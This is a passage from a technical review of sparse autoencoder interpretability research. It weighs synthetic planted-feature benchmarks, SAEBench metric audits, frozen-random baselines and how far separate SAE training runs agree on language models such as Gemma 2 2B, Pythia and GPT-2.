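Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since three of the four SAE designs failed even on planted features that fire independently. But in their own experiments, unequal firing rates, which are more realistic than equal ones, helped BatchTopK and hurt TopK. Difficulty therefore depends on the SAE design, and the synthetic data isn't necessarily easier than the language model for every design.

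Some conclusions from planted tests don't depend on how closely the synthetic data resembles a real network. Three of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of the correct directions. One such case is enough to refute the general rule that good reconstruction implies correct features. Planted tests are better at providing counterexamples like this than at predicting how a particular design will do on a particular network.

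Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training. Their results show that these are one bottleneck, but can't rule out others in a language model, because the benchmark has no curved features.

### Do the two settings behave alike?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue from resemblance. They list five patterns that appear both on their benchmark and in SAEs trained on language models:

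- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality although they reconstruct poorly.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but do badly on tests of latent quality.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes do.
- A higher L0 raises the latents' recall and lowers their precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

The researchers cite earlier language-model studies for all five results, so none of them was first predicted from the benchmark. Almost any generator would probably have produced the third and fourth. Probes trained on the correct answers should beat latents trained without them, and an SAE that activates more latents will usually catch more of a feature's appearances and raise more false alarms. The near-tie in the fifth came after the researchers tuned JumpReLU's settings for the synthetic data.

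The first two patterns are better evidence, because a different generator could have produced a different order. Korznikov and colleagues' generator did, with TopK far ahead and Matryoshka no better than the others. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put two thirds of their features in trees because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with hierarchies. The match may therefore mean that language models contain hierarchies, but it is weak evidence that the benchmark can predict anything new.

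The benchmark's one new finding is that matching pursuit exploits chance overlaps between directions. If this also happens in language models, matching pursuit's lead in reconstruction should be larger in models with fewer dimensions, other things being equal. The researchers didn't test this.

Researchers have also used other tests on planted features to predict results in language models, with mixed success. Sharkey and colleagues expected the signs that had identified good settings on synthetic data to appear in their small transformer, but most of those signs did not appear. Zhang and colleagues' first preregistered prediction for Pythia-160M also failed. The most successful prediction probably came from the proxy for L0, which worked on planted features and then gave an L0 of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B, near where sparse-probing scores peaked.

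### Judging the metrics with planted data

That last comparison depends on sparse probing being a good score, and the scores for language-model SAEs also have problems. In May 2026, Chanin audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite, and used planted data to check whether SAEs that recover more features also score higher.

The planted part used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. It also included the random and shuffled control SAEs and the oracle described earlier. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or the fact-editing test this way, because the first needs text and the second needs a real language model. The other tests have synthetic versions:

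- **Sparse probing** now asks questions such as "is feature 1,347 on?" Some questions combine two or three features, since a human concept may not match a single feature in the network.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of four sibling features and removes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is how much more that probe suffers than the other three.
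- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe for feature T on samples where T and another feature, S, always appear together, so the probe learns to rely on both. It then removes the latents most associated with S and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC, the measure of true recovery, across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means both rank the SAEs in the same order. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed latents in TPP and SCR.

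| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP, features frequent enough to have a latent | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare to have a latent | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery best, but its scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This saturation may be specific to planted data, where each question has a clear answer. Accuracy with five latents was only 0.85 and 0.87 on two public Gemma SAEs.

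TPP was uninformative at its standard setting of 10 latents. It also tracked recovery better on the control features, which the SAEs weren't expected to have learned. TPP and recovery should have been unrelated on those features.

The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting, also 10 latents, though the metric otherwise looks acceptable there. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs scored worse. This may be because a good SAE stores S in a few latents, so nearly all of the 500, an eighth of the dictionary, are unrelated to S and may include some that the probe needs to detect T.

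SCR's agreement with the truth also changed with the generator. Chanin trained new SAEs on three altered versions of the benchmark. At the standard setting, the correlation was +0.90 when strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers this swing too large to be sampling noise in the tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and two unrelated rankings of five items typically correlate at around ±0.5, so the swing is weaker evidence against SCR than the result for the oracle.

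Chanin's evidence against TPP and SCR comes from a real network as well as planted data. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell as training continued when the test removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. This check doesn't require knowing the true features, and its agreement with the result on planted data is one of the clearer signs that planted results can carry over.

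The audit also shows that current language-model scores could seldom confirm a correct SynthSAEBench ranking of two similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants clearly better than chance, and four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or preserves the model's output. The scores ranked very different SAEs fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the four similar variants.

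### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the language-model scores in another way, by checking how well SAEs with random parts could do on them. They trained the three baselines mentioned earlier alongside ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the baseline that holds the decoder near its random start, each column keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

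| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder held near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines come close to trained SAEs, though the paper's abstract says they match them. The abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, using the best baseline for each metric. The baseline with 0.69 on probing got only 0.55 on editing, and the one with 0.73 on editing got 0.66 on probing. The researchers' significance tests, over three random seeds, favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

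The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew directions with the same covariance as real activations, so the columns already tended to point in directions where activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell to 0.43. Freezing the decoder also does little to hurt probing results, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

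A column held near its starting direction can still learn a lot about a feature. If its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By chance, the best random column would reach only about 0.10 with a given feature. This weakens the argument of Korznikov and colleagues, who infer that the baseline must be making good use of nearly random directions because a chance match above 0.8 is so unlikely. Their argument is stronger for a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31. Probing with one latent then scored 0.64 and editing 0.68, so most of the performance survived.

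The editing scores at the other two sites are hard to interpret. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.527, and one collapsed baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. The trained SAEs at these sites barely beat an edit that changes nothing, so a baseline that matches them is weak evidence.

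Chanin's random control is a useful comparison because it has no trained weights. On layer 12 of Gemma, it scored worse than the trained SAE on all six benchmarks, including 0.69 against 0.79 for interpretability and 0.29 against 0.70 for editing, so the benchmarks can distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one. Shi and colleagues pointed out that the frozen baselines still had trained parts, and those parts presumably account for much of the baselines' scores.

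The baselines do show that a good score doesn't guarantee that individual columns are features of the network. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They go further when they dismiss TopK's success on planted features, because that dismissal relies on the same scores. If the scores can't show whether an SAE has found the features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

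### Do separate training runs agree?

Sharkey and colleagues used agreement between dictionaries of different sizes as a substitute for known features. *Position* proposes comparing SAEs of the same size that start from different random weights. Its measure, the pairwise MCC, matches features one-to-one between two learned dictionaries.

The paper tests whether agreement between runs tracks recovery of planted features, using 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active per sample. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with the planted features, and L1 SAEs reached 0.63. During training, agreement between runs rose along with true recovery and ended at similar values. However, 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.6 after matching, so the L1 result is close to chance. The experiment shows that agreement tracks recovery when the SAE ends up nearly perfect or nearly random,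 but it provides less evidence about the cases in between.

Training runs can agree closely without recovering the true features. Suppose each of two learned columns has a cosine of c with the true feature. If their errors are unrelated, the cosine between the columns is c². The agreement of 0.80 that *Position* reports for TopK SAEs on language-model activations would then correspond to a cosine of about 0.89 with the true feature. But if both columns have the same error, they agree perfectly whatever c is. Hedging and absorption can produce shared errors, since correlated features pull every run towards the same blend.

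Low agreement between SAEs doesn't imply failure either. If a network has four times as many features as each SAE has latents, two SAEs could learn correct but different subsets.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one to one between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,072 latents, 30% were shared.

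These percentages are compatible with an average agreement of 0.80. If 60% of the latents in two dictionaries matched exactly and the rest had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared.

Across nine SAE training runs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so the other runs had evidently missed them. Agreement also fell as the dictionary grew, so wider SAEs weren't converging on one complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

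In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others, with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. With more training, the unstable share fell, levelling off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

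This resembles the planted results, in which SAEs recovered frequent features better than rare ones. But rarity isn't the only possible cause. The unstable latents spanned much the same part of the activation space in each run, though the latents themselves differed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs from different starts found the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

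A plane has only two dimensions, so many sets of directions in it can rebuild the same points, and each run learned a different set. SAEs covering a circular feature could also learn different directions in each run. Unlike a benchmark, this experiment began with a pattern in a language model, and the researchers generated planted data to test one explanation for it. The results show that crowded planes are enough to produce the pattern, but the researchers say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

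Their control with an untrained network is the best argument for measuring agreement between runs. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, while automated interpretability scores could still be high.

It doesn't rank SAE designs in the same order as planted features do, though. The table sets Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2, at an L0 of about 60, beside the average MCC on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 25:

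| SAE | Latents stable across runs, GPT-2 | Latents unstable across runs, GPT-2 | MCC, SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.604 |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 3.4% | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 52% | 9.7% | 0.757 |

L1 SAEs are the most reproducible on GPT-2 but have the worst directions on the benchmark. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, the reverse of the small planted test in *Position*. Perhaps the benchmark's ranking doesn't carry over to GPT-2, or perhaps L1 SAEs consistently learn the same wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design from five random seeds, so their SAEs could help to separate these explanations. If their L1 SAEs agree closely with one another despite their MCC of 0.60, high agreement on a language model is poor evidence of recovery. If they disagree, the benchmark fails to reproduce the consistency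 of L1 SAEs on real networks.
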